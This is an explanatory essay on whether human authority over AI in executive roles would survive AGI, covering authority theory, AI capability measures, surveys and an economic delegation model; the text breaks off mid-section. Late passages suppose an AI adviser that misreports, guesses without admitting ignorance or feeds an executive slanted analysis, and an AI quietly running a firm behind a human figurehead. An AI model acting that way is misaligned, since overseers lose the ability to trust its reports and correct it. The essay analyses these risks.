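# Human authority over AI in executive roles, and whether it would survive AGI that simulates human minds

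## What executive authority is, and what it means to simulate a human mind

Human predominance means that humans, rather than artificial intelligence (AI), have the last word in running a firm. This is normal in business today. People hold the top posts, and AI systems forecast demand, draft plans and recommend actions to them. People disagree about how long this will last. A 2021 interview study proposed a "Vizier-Shah theory", named after a royal adviser and a ruler, in which AI remains the adviser until an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can fully simulate human mental states. AGI is AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks.

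Both parts of that claim are ambiguous. A person can have formal authority to make the final decision but very little influence over it in practice. "Simulating human mental states" can mean several different things, some of which an AI might achieve long before others.

### Who decides in a company

In a typical company with shares, the shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The chief executive runs the firm: they choose a strategy, divide money among projects, hire senior managers and answer to the board for the results. This structure varies by country (large German companies have one board to manage and another to supervise), and in a small firm one person may be owner, director and chief executive.

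Shareholders give away most of their power over a firm. According to *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), they typically keep a say over mergers, changes to the corporate charter, directors' conflicts of interest, and who sits on the board. Nearly everything else belongs to the directors, who leave the daily running of the firm to the chief executive.

An AI executive is an AI system that makes the decisions of a chief executive or director, whatever its legal title. Because executives answer to someone above them, an AI executive would not by itself end human predominance. A human board could give an AI the chief executive's whole job and still keep the power to replace it, as boards now replace human executives. It is less certain that the board would know enough to use that power well.

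### The right to decide and the power to decide

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision. Real authority is effective control over what the firm decides, whoever holds the right. If a manager signs whatever an adviser drafts, the manager has formal authority and the adviser has real authority.

The gap is much older than AI. Aghion and Tirole found it commonplace at every level of a company: shareholders have limited control over their directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often simply approve whatever the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole built a mathematical model of this, and their explanation rests on who knows what. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because by overruling him she would risk picking something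 worse.

So rubber-stamping can be a boss's best move, given how little she knows about the proposal. Overload makes rubber-stamping more common, because a boss who oversees too many activities has no time to learn about each one and ends up endorsing projects that serve her badly. Urgency has a similar effect. Directors who first engage with the annual report when it arrives for approval usually have to approve it, because they have no time left to investigate it.

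Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates who pursue their own careers and perks, which an AI adviser may not do. But their mechanism applies to any adviser, human or not, who knows more than the person who signs, when that person has too little time to catch up. A chief executive who receives fifty well-argued AI recommendations a day is in that position.

The share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to who is in control. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, distinguishes carrying out a step from steering the whole activity. Steering means setting the goal and the criteria, choosing the next step, deciding when to stop and making the final judgement. A chief executive might have an AI gather the figures and write every page of a study on which rival to buy. She can still hold real authority if she chose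 the question and decided what would count as a good deal. She might instead write every page herself, but take the shortlist of rivals and the criteria for comparing them from the AI. An auditor would then find a human author and signature throughout, and would miss that the AI had settled most of the matter before she began.

Real authority can also move back from AI to people. Ru gives the example of someone who suffers a serious AI error and afterwards uses AI as much as ever, but checks its sources and compares its answers with others before deciding. A firm that tracked only how often its managers used AI would miss this shift.

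### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe human control by where a person stands in the "loop" that runs from a machine's decision to its effect. With a human in the loop, an AI decision takes effect only after a person approves it, as when a manager releases each payment to a supplier. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene, as when a manager monitors outgoing payments and can halt them. With humans out of the loop, the AI acts and nobody can intervene, as when a manager learns of the payments only from the monthly accounts.

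The firm chooses where a person stands in the decision process. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eighteen senior practitioners about AI in software engineering. One of them, an engineering lead at a retail bank, said that the AI there only proposes, and the person using it has to judge each proposal sound before approving it. That person is kept in the loop by the bank's own policy rather than by anything about the model, so the bank can relax the requirement, one type of decision at a time.

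These labels describe procedure and can mislead about real authority. A person in the loop who approves everything has less control than a person on the loop who watches closely and sometimes stops the system. Approval is useful only if the approver can pick out the bad proposals. A development lead in airline crew planning told Bosch and colleagues about the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most of the AI's outputs are right but nobody can reliably tell which ones are wrong.

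The same interviewee saw the most value from AI in recovering from disruptions in real time, where results come back within seconds, and the least in monthly planning, where they take weeks. Many executive decisions take much longer to show results. A board may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was wise. Until then, whoever approved it can judge the AI's proposal only by how convincing it looks.

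### Three meanings of a simulated mind

AI "with a human mind" may mean AI that behaves as a human would, copies one particular person, or is conscious.

Behaviour is the easiest of these to test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with the imitation game. In its familiar form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator often guesses wrong. Nobody has to inspect the machine's insides or define thinking to run the game.

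Copying a particular person is a different task from passing for human, and in one way a stricter one. An AI can pass for human by giving answers that some person might plausibly give, but to stand in for a company's founder, it has to give the answers that founder would give, including the stubborn and mistaken ones. The extreme version is whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. More modest attempts work from what a person has said or written, and how well they succeed has to be tested by experiment.

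Consciousness is the hardest to pin down. A conscious being feels something when it is in pain or sees red. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, published in 1980, is the best-known argument against inferring an inner life from competent behaviour. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program, however good its output, is not enough for understanding. His argument is strictly about understanding, but the same doubt extends to consciousness.

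Many of Searle's opponents are functionalists, who hold that what makes something a mental state is what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state tends to result from bodily damage and makes a creature wince, protect the injury and want the feeling to stop. A silicon machine with a state that played the same role would also be in pain. A common reply to Searle along these lines is that the person is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do everything in their head. The person would then be the whole system and, Searle thought, would still not understand Chinese.

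Functionalists hold that a machine needs the right internal organisation, as well as the right output, to have a mind. A machine that looked up every reply in an impossibly large table might win the imitation game, but nothing inside it would play the roles of belief, desire or pain.

### Why a firm may need only the behaviour

In the 2021 claim, "fully simulate human mental states" could require consciousness or only behaviour. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so firms could still be arguing about whether the condition had been met long after they had handed over their decisions. Here, mind simulation has the narrower, testable meaning of reproducing the judgements and behaviour that human mental states produce, whether or not the machine feels anything.

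There is a good case that running a firm requires no more than this. A board cannot inspect its chief executive's experiences, so it judges the person by their decisions, their results, and how well they negotiate, explain and persuade. An AI that matched a capable executive in all of these would give the board everything it now uses to choose between candidates. Suppliers would also sign sensible contracts from a system that, like the Chinese Room, produced them without understanding them.

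The job may not require even human-like behaviour. Chess programs beat every human player without playing like one, and an AI might likewise set prices or divide up a budget well by methods that no executive would use. In that case the threshold in the 2021 claim is too high, and control could pass to AI before any machine simulated a mind in full. However, much of an executive's work is anticipating how staff will take a reorganisation, whether a rival will match a price cut, or what a regulator will tolerate. An AI executive would need a good model of how other people think and react, though it could have one without having a human-like character of its own.

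Consciousness could still matter, mostly because of how people around the AI respond. Trust is one example. Employees may accept a painful decision from someone they believe also finds it painful, but refuse the same decision from a machine. This effect depends on what the employees believe, so it could persist even if they were mistaken about the machine.

Holding executives accountable works partly because they mind losing money, reputation or liberty. A fine or a prison sentence would have no obvious effect on a system that doesn't mind losing anything, although its owners could still change it or switch it off. Many people also think that blame makes sense only for someone who understands what they did, so Searle's question of whether a program can understand anything also bears on whether an AI executive could be blamed.

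Legal status is less closely tied to consciousness. Companies can own property, sign contracts and be sued, so the law can grant some rights and duties to entities that aren't conscious. But a law may reserve an office for a natural person, which means a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. A conscious AI would not qualify, though convincing evidence that it was conscious would strengthen any campaign to change the rule.

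### What AI agents can do in late 2026

The most widely cited measure of how much work an AI agent can do on its own comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's researchers time people on a set of tasks, run the AI on the same tasks, fit a curve for how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and find the point where the curve crosses 50%. The human time indicates how difficult a task is, and the AI usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which records its results, explains that most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can score. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire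 could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project, and warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news account of that report, cites The Information for the finding that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*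 (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish at those companies by 33 and 41 times. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate, so it can't be used to correct the work-week figure directly, but it is a reason not to treat that figure as a measure of ordinary office work. For executives, the most relevant results concern judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Faisal, its staff found none good enough to use, although the newest model was "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a company's strategy is more like those tasks than like fixing code, because no one can check the answer on the day.

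## Interviews, surveys and past forecasts: what people expect

The idea that AI will remain an adviser until it can simulate a human mind comes from *The feasibility of artificial intelligence performing as CEO* (Ünal and Kılınç, 2021), published in the journal *Foresight*. Between July 2018 and February 2019, Ünal and Kılınç interviewed 27 people in Turkey face to face. The interviewees were academics in AI, philosophy or management, experts or artists working with AI, and people from business.

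Ünal and Kılınç used grounded theory, a method for building a theory out of interviews or observations instead of testing an existing one. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced it in 1967. A researcher labels each passage of an interview with the idea it contains, compares it with the passages already labelled, and groups the labels into broader categories. The researcher uses the early results to decide whom to interview next. If several engineers bring up consciousness, for example, the next interview might be with a philosopher. The researcher stops when new interviews add nothing to the categories, then proposes how the categories fit together. Ünal and Kılınç followed Glaser's "classic" version of the method, in which researchers put off reading the literature on their topic so that it doesn't shape the categories.

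This method produces hypotheses for others to test. Interviewees are also chosen for the new ideas they might add, so a majority among the 27 is very weak evidence of what most managers think, in Turkey or anywhere else. The interviews are more useful as a collection of considerations that informed people raise.

### From vizier to shah

The theory has five categories, ordered from present AI to an AI in charge. The first is narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task. The next three are the "hard problems" on the way to more general AI, the debates around them, and possible solutions. The last, "AI as a CEO", contains four models of how AI might take part in running a firm.

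In the Vizier model, AI advises and a human makes the final decision, as in most firms today. In the Vizier-Shah model, the human ruler merges with the AI adviser. In the Shah model, an AGI is the chief executive. In the Swarm-Shah model, a distributed system replaces the single chief executive.

These models describe who formally holds the top post. If the human signs whatever the Vizier drafts, real authority lies with the AI, much as it would under a Shah.

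The two remaining models are harder to classify. A merged human and AI counts as human predominance only if the person can still notice and reject what the machine contributes. Someone whose ideas already include the machine's input when they form would have no separate opinion to compare it with. With a Swarm-Shah, it is hard to find a decision to overrule. If a pricing system, a hiring system and a purchasing system adjust to one another all day, the firm's strategy may emerge from thousands of choices that a board would think too small to discuss.

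### "As soon as" or "until"

The theory's central sentence appears to contain a slip. Ünal and Kılınç write that humans will predominate "as soon as" someone invents an AGI that can fully simulate human mental states, which literally means that human predominance begins when such an AGI arrives. But humans already predominate, and the theory describes a progression from an AI adviser to an AI chief executive. In that context, the sentence makes sense only if "as soon as" means "until".

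The corrected theory has a different problem, because most of the interviewees thought humans would keep the final say even after such an AGI existed. If they are right, human predominance will not end when AGI is invented.

The two can be reconciled by reading the theory as being about what AI is able to do, and the interviewees as predicting what firms will choose. Before the threshold, firms would have to keep a human in charge because AI can't do the job. After it, they could hand over to AI but might decide not to. The threshold would then be necessary but not sufficient for an AI chief executive, and the word "until" would overstate what the interviews support.

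The interviewees could also be right about the last word, and the theory right about the chief executive, if an AGI held the top management job and human directors kept the power to dismiss it. A human veto, which Parry and colleagues examined in a 2016 article on automated leadership, would also keep the last word with humans while AI made most of the decisions.

Neither reading supports the claim that human predominance ends when AI can simulate a mind. To establish that claim, someone would have to show that firms with a capable AI come under pressure to give it final authority, and that owners and lawmakers yield to that pressure, and interviews can't settle either point.

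### Weak points in the theory

All the interviews took place in Turkey, where family-controlled groups own much of big business, and this may have influenced the answers. A founding family often wants its own members at the top for reasons of status and inheritance, and even an excellent AI would not serve those aims. Investors with small stakes in hundreds of companies have no such attachment and might be quicker to accept any chief executive who raised the share price.

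The dates of the interviews are a bigger problem. The last ones took place in February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model whose writing often wandered off the subject. The most famous AI achievement of the preceding years was the defeat of a champion at the board game Go by AlphaGo, a clear case of narrow AI. It was natural then to picture a world of narrow systems, followed by a leap to AGI.

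Current models fit neither category well. One model can draft a contract, write software and comment on a marketing plan, so it is hardly narrow. Yet the same models fall short of people in some kinds of judgement, as METR found when it asked them to design evaluations. The theory doesn't cover a system that is far better than a human executive at half the job and worse at the other half. A firm with such a system might give it authority over one kind of decision at a time, and never have to choose between a human and an AGI.

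A third weakness is that Ünal and Kılınç treat NP-complete problems as a barrier to AGI. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case. For example, suppose a firm has 40 possible projects, each with a cost and an expected profit, and wants to know whether some selection costs less than $100 million and earns more than $30 million. Adding up the costs and profits of one selection is quick, but there are 2^40 selections, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra project doubles the number.

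Human executives can't solve such problems efficiently either. They fund the projects that look best and stop when the money runs out. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called this "satisficing", which means accepting a good enough option rather than searching for the best. Computers also use shortcuts, and use them far better than people do. Ordinary software finds the best selection among 40 projects in well under a second. This is possible because "NP-complete" describes how the difficulty can grow in the worst cases, and a typical budget is much easier than those. Since AGI means matching humans, a task that humans can't do either doesn't rule it out.

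### What executives tell pollsters

More people have been surveyed on the narrower question of what executives and the public say they want. Most of these polls come from companies with something to sell, and small changes in wording produce very different results.

The best-known survey was done in 2023 for edX, which offers online courses to workers. According to Fortune (2023), it covered more than 1,500 executives and knowledge workers. Nearly half of the chief executives thought AI could replace "most" or all of their own role, and 47% of the executives thought this would be a good thing. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, from the research firm that worked on the survey, instead reports that 49% of chief executives believed most or all of their role "should" be automated or replaced. The difference in wording matters because a chief executive might think AI could do most of the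 job and still not want it to.

Even with the stronger wording, these executives may not want to give up control. Andy Morgan, a manager at edX, told Fortune that AI could free chief executives to spend more time on leadership. AI could then do "most" of the role without gaining real authority, as long as the human still chose the goals.

edX had an interest in the results, since workers who fear that AI will overtake their skills are potential customers. A vice president at 2U, edX's parent company, says in a testimonial for Workplace Intelligence that the collaboration helped launch one of 2U's most successful campaigns and praises the media coverage. This doesn't make the figures false, but it's a reason to want the full questionnaire before relying on them.

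Mercuri Urval, which recruits executives and so has the opposite interest, published a survey with a contrasting headline. *Discover why 80% of executives believe AI will not replace them* draws on responses from 112 chief executives and country managers in Switzerland, Germany and the United States. Three quarters of them also thought that personal leadership was becoming more important as automation spread. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can expect AI to take over most of their tasks and still expect to keep their post.

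Executives rate AI most highly as an adviser. In 2025 Dataiku, an AI software company, published a survey of about 500 chief executives. In it, 94% said an AI agent could give business advice at least as good as a human board member's, and 89% said AI could produce a better strategic plan than a member of their executive team (Fortune, 2025). Half thought AI could replace three or four members of that team in strategic planning. In Canada, IBM found that 65% of chief executives were comfortable using AI to inform major strategic decisions, The Logic reports.

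In all of these questions, AI is the Vizier. They concern the quality of its plans and advice, and assume that the chief executive answering stays in charge. But if 89% of chief executives really believe that AI plans better than their senior colleagues, Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that they will seldom overrule it. Even respondents who would never make AI chief executive may therefore already be willing to let it have considerable real authority.

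*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) cites a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, in which 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make as AI improves. Board Intelligence builds AI software for boards, so it benefits if directors think the question is pressing. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, imagines an AI that sits in on meetings and interrupts directors when they are about to make a mistake, but she calls giving AI a formal legal vote "a dangerous leap".

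That line may limit AI's influence less than it seems to. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards had reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. If a board is split four to four, an adviser whose opinion settles the matter has as much effect as a ninth director with a vote, but the minutes would show only that a human majority approved the decision.

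### What the public says

Watch Chest, a luxury watch retailer, asked 2,180 US adults whether AI should replace top executives such as chief executives and finance chiefs, in the largest recent poll on the question. Security Today's *Americans Oppose Replacing Corporate Leaders With AI* (2026) reports that most said no, though they generally accepted AI as a tool for improving business decisions. About 75% of women wanted humans to stay in these roles, as did a slight majority of men.

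Support for AI executives was highest among people aged 45 to 60, at 42%, followed by those aged 30 to 44, at 38%. It was about 21% among people aged 18 to 29, who are often the first to adopt new technology, and 17% among people over 60. Support rose with income, from 16% of people earning under $50,000 to nearly 55% of those earning between $150,000 and $199,999. Opposition was strongest in the Midwest, at almost 82%.

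These numbers are imprecise. Support was about 45% among men and 25% among women, which implies roughly 35% of adults overall, but weighting the age groups by their share of the US adult population gives only about 29%. The two totals should agree in a properly weighted poll, and the gap between them is well beyond the stated margin of error of 2.1 points. That margin also assumes a random sample, whereas Watch Chest gathered its answers through SurveyMonkey, an online survey service. The finding about high earners is even less reliable. If one respondent in ten fell into that bracket, the group has around 200 people and a margin of about seven points, so the true share may not be a majority.

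The clear majority's opposition is probably real, since only a much larger error would reverse it. But a third of adults is a large share to support something that hardly any company has tried. Part of that support may reflect dislike of executives more than confidence in AI. Respondents chose between replacing top executives and keeping them, and some would presumably have welcomed any replacement.

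Canadians also appear cautious about giving executive posts to algorithms, according to Sandle (2026) in *Who should lead in the age of AI?*. Sandle argues that a firm that replaced all its human executives might lose more in reputation than it gained in operations. Wilson (2026), in *Canadians prefer human judgment over AI for high-stakes HR decisions*, reports a similar preference for human judgment in personnel matters.

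In Canada, a survey by the consultancy EY (2026) found that 72% of respondents consider human oversight essential even when AI systems perform accurately. This suggests that they want oversight for reasons beyond catching mistakes, and that demand for it wouldn't disappear as AI became more accurate. The finding is in line with the interviewees in Turkey who expected humans to keep the final say over an AGI. Accountability may be one reason, as two thirds of the Canadians worried that organisations wouldn't answer for harm done by AI. However, "oversight" could mean anything from a human in the loop to an annual audit.

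An older Canadian survey shows how much the framing of a question matters. The consulting firm Intensions asked 2,299 adults about their bosses, and Splinter's *A quarter of Canadians think a computer program would be more ethical* reports that 26% believed "an unbiased computer program" would be more trustworthy and ethical than their workplace leaders. Whether a program would be unbiased is the most disputed point, and because the question assumed it, it is perhaps surprising that the figure wasn't higher.

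### Would people accept an AI boss in practice?

Poll respondents answer questions about a situation that almost nobody has experienced. Experiments are a little more realistic, because participants judge a specific decision or have a reason to care about the outcome.

In 2018 Min Kyung Lee published an online experiment in which people read about a managerial decision and were told that either a human or an algorithm had made it. For assigning and scheduling work, participants found the algorithm about as fair and trustworthy as the human. For hiring and evaluating workers, they trusted the algorithm less, thought it less fair and felt worse about its decisions, even though the decisions were identical. An AI executive would make both kinds of decision, so staff might hardly notice if it set the production schedule but object strongly if it chose whom to promote.

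Seeing an algorithm make mistakes also puts people off it, an effect that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They gave participants forecasting tasks, such as using applications to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had watched a statistical model at work were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. An AI chief executive with a better record than any human would still make some expensive public errors, and on this evidence people would hold them against it more than against a person.

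In a follow-up published in 2018, the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. How much they could adjust them made little difference. People seemed to care more about having some say than about having control. If employees and directors are like this, a firm could win acceptance for an AI executive by giving humans a limited power to amend its decisions. Humans would then formally have the final say, but the AI would decide nearly everything.

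These participants were making forecasts for small sums or judging imaginary workplaces, so the results may not carry over to people with careers or savings at stake. The polls are also limited because boards, not the general public, appoint chief executives on behalf of shareholders. Public opinion affects a firm when customers leave, staff resign or politicians respond to voters, but a dislike that people mention to a pollster may be too weak to change what they buy, where they work or how they vote.

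### Sam Altman's view

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks it will be harder to get people to accept an AI chief executive than to build one that can do the job. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he said it would be shameful if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When his interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, suggested that he meant only parts of the company, Altman replied that he meant all of it, eventually. He asks himself what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, and uses the answers to plan how the company should be organised.

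Cowen then asked how long it would be before AI ran 85% of a significant division of OpenAI. Altman answered "some small single-digit number of years". Cowen expected that in about two and a half years, two or three people with AI could run a billion-dollar company. Altman thought AI would be capable of it sooner, but that society and people inside organisations might take much longer to get comfortable with it. He said people trust other people far more than they trust AI, "even if that's irrational", but that on most actual decisions, "maybe the AI is pretty good pretty soon".

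The polls and experiments support what Altman said about trust. His confidence about AI's ability is harder to assess, and he runs a company that sells AI to businesses. He was less confident later in the same conversation, when Cowen asked how OpenAI learns what it needs to know about working in countries such as Saudi Arabia. Altman said that it brings in experts, and that he didn't expect GPT-6, then unreleased, to have that kind of intangible knowledge. A chief executive relies on such knowledge in any large negotiation, though an AI executive could hire experts too.

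Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, thought AI could take over much of a chief executive's work in communicating, spotting problems and giving staff feedback. But he said "you can't really truly 'replace' the CEO" (Fortune, 2023). He expected AI to automate management widely and leave companies with fewer layers.

Altman suggested that he could stay on for the public side of the job while AI worked out what to do. Two management professors writing in Stuff (2026) call this "the reversal of the Mechanical Turk", because the original was an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside, while Altman's version hides the machine behind a human. The professors object that leadership calls for empathy and ethical judgement, which they say computers can't have. They accept that an AI might convince employees that it cared about them, but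 insist that "none of this would be true".

Their objection concerns what the machine feels or understands, so it doesn't show that a firm with a hidden AI executive would be badly run. It does raise the problem of deception, because employees who think they are following a person's judgement would be following a machine's. Hiding the AI behind a human chief executive could also avoid most of the public resistance, since people who tell pollsters they want a human in charge would see one. That person might hold every formal power of the job and use none of them. Human predominance would then have ended, and nobody outside the firm would have a reason to object.

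### How earlier forecasts turned out

Altman's forecasts are too recent to score, but older ones can be checked. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace humans in every function in an organisation. In 1965 he wrote more generally that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Neither prediction was close to coming true by 1985. Computers then ran payrolls and tracked stock, and the most advanced commercial AI consisted of "expert systems", which applied rules collected from specialists in one narrow field.

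Simon's predictions tended to be right about the direction of change but far too early. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a match 39 years later.

Simon's 1960 essay also contained a better prediction, which people quote less often. He thought firms would use machines where their advantage over people was greatest, and people where it was smallest, so people would still have plenty to do even in an organisation whose machines could do everything. This argument doesn't depend on when machines become that capable, and it bears directly on the 2021 theory. An AI could pass the threshold of simulating a human mind and still leave executives in place if its time was worth more elsewhere.

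A later forecast was more accurate. In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked more than 800 executives and experts in information and communications technology when they expected various milestones. About 45% expected the first AI machine on a company's board of directors by 2025. That year Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI a board seat and a vote, although Birchall notes that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment illegal.

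Whether the 45% were right depends on what counts as being on a board. An AI whose votes may have no legal force arguably isn't on one. The forecast also didn't cover anything that would show whether AI had gained power, such as how many companies would follow or whether human directors would vote with the AI. One AI director at one state fund is enough to satisfy the wording, while humans still predominate almost everywhere else. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but that this was still "very uncommon".

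The deadlines for some predictions are still years away. In 2017 Jack Ma, then chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, said that within 30 years, or by 2047, a robot would probably appear on the cover of *Time* magazine as the best chief executive.

By coincidence, AI researchers gave the same year for something much broader. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. When the 2023 survey asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and both questions asked only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would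 adopt it. The 69-year gap suggests that even experts find it much easier to imagine AI doing all of a person's work than holding that person's job.

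## Economic models of who decides inside a firm

Aghion and Tirole's model, applied to an AI subordinate, shows how far control can shift without any change in formal rights.

### A human boss with an AI agent

Suppose a chief executive has to choose one of several projects, or none, and an AI researches them for her. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to pick at random.

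Both then investigate. The chief executive learns what every project would pay with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The AI does the same with probability e. The best project for the firm earns a profit of B. The AI may favour a different project, perhaps because its training rewarded sales rather than profit. The probability that its favourite is the firm's best is α. In the simplest version of the model, the AI's favourite earns the firm nothing if it is not the firm's best.

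If the chief executive is informed, she picks the best project whatever the AI recommends, and the firm earns B. If only the AI is informed, she receives a recommendation that she can't judge. Approving it earns B with probability α and rejecting it earns nothing, so she approves. If neither is informed, the AI admits it and the firm does nothing. Leaving aside the cost of her time, her expected payoff is

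E·B + (1−E)·e·α·B

and the AI in effect decides with probability (1−E)·e.

Suppose an executive has time to study her projects, so that E = 0.6, and has a mediocre AI with e = 0.5. The AI decides 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. If she instead has far more projects than she can study, so that E falls to 0.05, and a much better AI with e = 0.95, the AI decides 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90% of the time, even though she can still overrule any recommendation.

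She would also be unwise to use that right more often. Suppose the best project earns $100 million and the AI's preferred project matches hers only half the time (α = 0.5). The overloaded executive expects about $50 million if she approves what she can't check, compared with $5 million if she ignores the AI and acts only on what she knows.

| With B = $100 million and α = 0.5 | Informed executive | Overloaded executive |
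|---|---|---|
| Human informed (E) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| AI informed (e) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Human decides | 60% | 5% |
| AI in effect decides | 20% | 90% |
| No project goes ahead | 20% | 5% |
| Payoff if she follows the AI when uninformed | $70 million | $50 million |
| Payoff if she ignores the AI | $60 million | $5 million |
| Payoff if the AI has the formal right to decide | $55 million | $48 million |

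The overloaded executive earns less than the informed one, even though her AI is much better, because half of the AI's top choices are useless to her.

The executive may have chosen to know so little. Being informed, rather than relying on the AI, is worth (1 − e·α)·B to her. That is $75 million with the mediocre AI and $52.5 million with the better one, and it would be only $14.5 million if the better AI also shared her preferences 90% of the time. An executive with limited hours would sensibly spend them on something else, so E falls as the AI improves, even if her workload doesn't grow.

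### What the right to overrule is worth

In the last row of the table, the firm gives the AI the formal right to decide, so the human chooses only when the AI is uninformed. This change costs the informed executive's firm $15 million and the overloaded executive's firm about $2.4 million. The overloaded executive's firm loses less because the right matters only when the executive and the AI are both informed and disagree, which seldom happens when the executive is informed 5% of the time.

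In this model, a firm therefore never gains by giving up the right, but may have little reason to defend it. If waiting for a human signature costs more than $2.4 million, for instance because a rival closes the deal first, the firm does better without the signature.

Aghion and Tirole's reasons for delegating formal authority apply poorly to AI. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into research, and people will accept lower pay for a job in which they make their own decisions. An AI presumably works as hard under supervision as without it, and it doesn't have to be persuaded to take the job. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans added an AI to the model in 2020 and found that a firm may let an employee decide even when the AI's choices would suit the firm better, because the employee would otherwise stop doing the research.

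Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", an arrangement between keeping the right to decide and giving it up, which closely resembles a human on the loop. The agent starts projects without approval, and the principal can stop them afterwards at a cost. The principal therefore corrects only mistakes that are large enough to justify that cost. Suppose that reversing a project costs $30 million. If an executive discovers that a different project would have earned $100 million more, she reverses the AI's decision. If the difference is $10 million, she leaves the decision alone, even though she knows that the AI chose badly.

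### What the model leaves out

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent can push his own favourite project, but he never pretends to know something he doesn't, because a guess might land on the project that would be a disaster for him. An AI may have no such reason to admit ignorance. If the mediocre AI in the example always produced a recommendation, half of its recommendations would be guesses, and the executive couldn't tell which ones.

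An AI that misreports could do more damage by feeding her false evidence. In the model, an informed executive has learned the true payoffs. A real executive who had read a slanted analysis would feel just as informed and choose with the same confidence, but the AI would have determined her choice. Some of the 60% of decisions that belong to the informed executive would then really be the AI's.

Whether to approve also depends on how much a bad project could lose. The calculation above assumes that the AI's preferred project earns nothing when it isn't the firm's best. If it loses $100 million instead, an executive who can't check it only breaks even by approving at α = 0.5. If it loses $300 million, she should approve only when α is above 0.75. Aghion and Tirole point out that even an uninformed executive can use her formal authority by refusing to sign until the agent has ruled out the projects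 that would lose money, provided it can show her evidence she can verify. For example, a board that can't tell whether an acquisition is the best one available could still require proof that the firm would survive if the deal failed.

Aghion and Tirole's main model also covers only a single decision. Over hundreds of decisions, an executive could learn how often the AI's preferred options suit her and adjust how closely she checks them. She could equally lose her skill at checking through lack of practice. Aghion and Tirole sketch a boss who has many subordinates and builds a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. This can look like rubber-stamping from outside, but the boss knows enough to overrule the subordinates and chooses not to.

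### A private adviser for the chief executive

A board can also lose influence when the chief executive gets her own AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a human chief executive who can take a hard problem to her directors or, secretly, to an AI.

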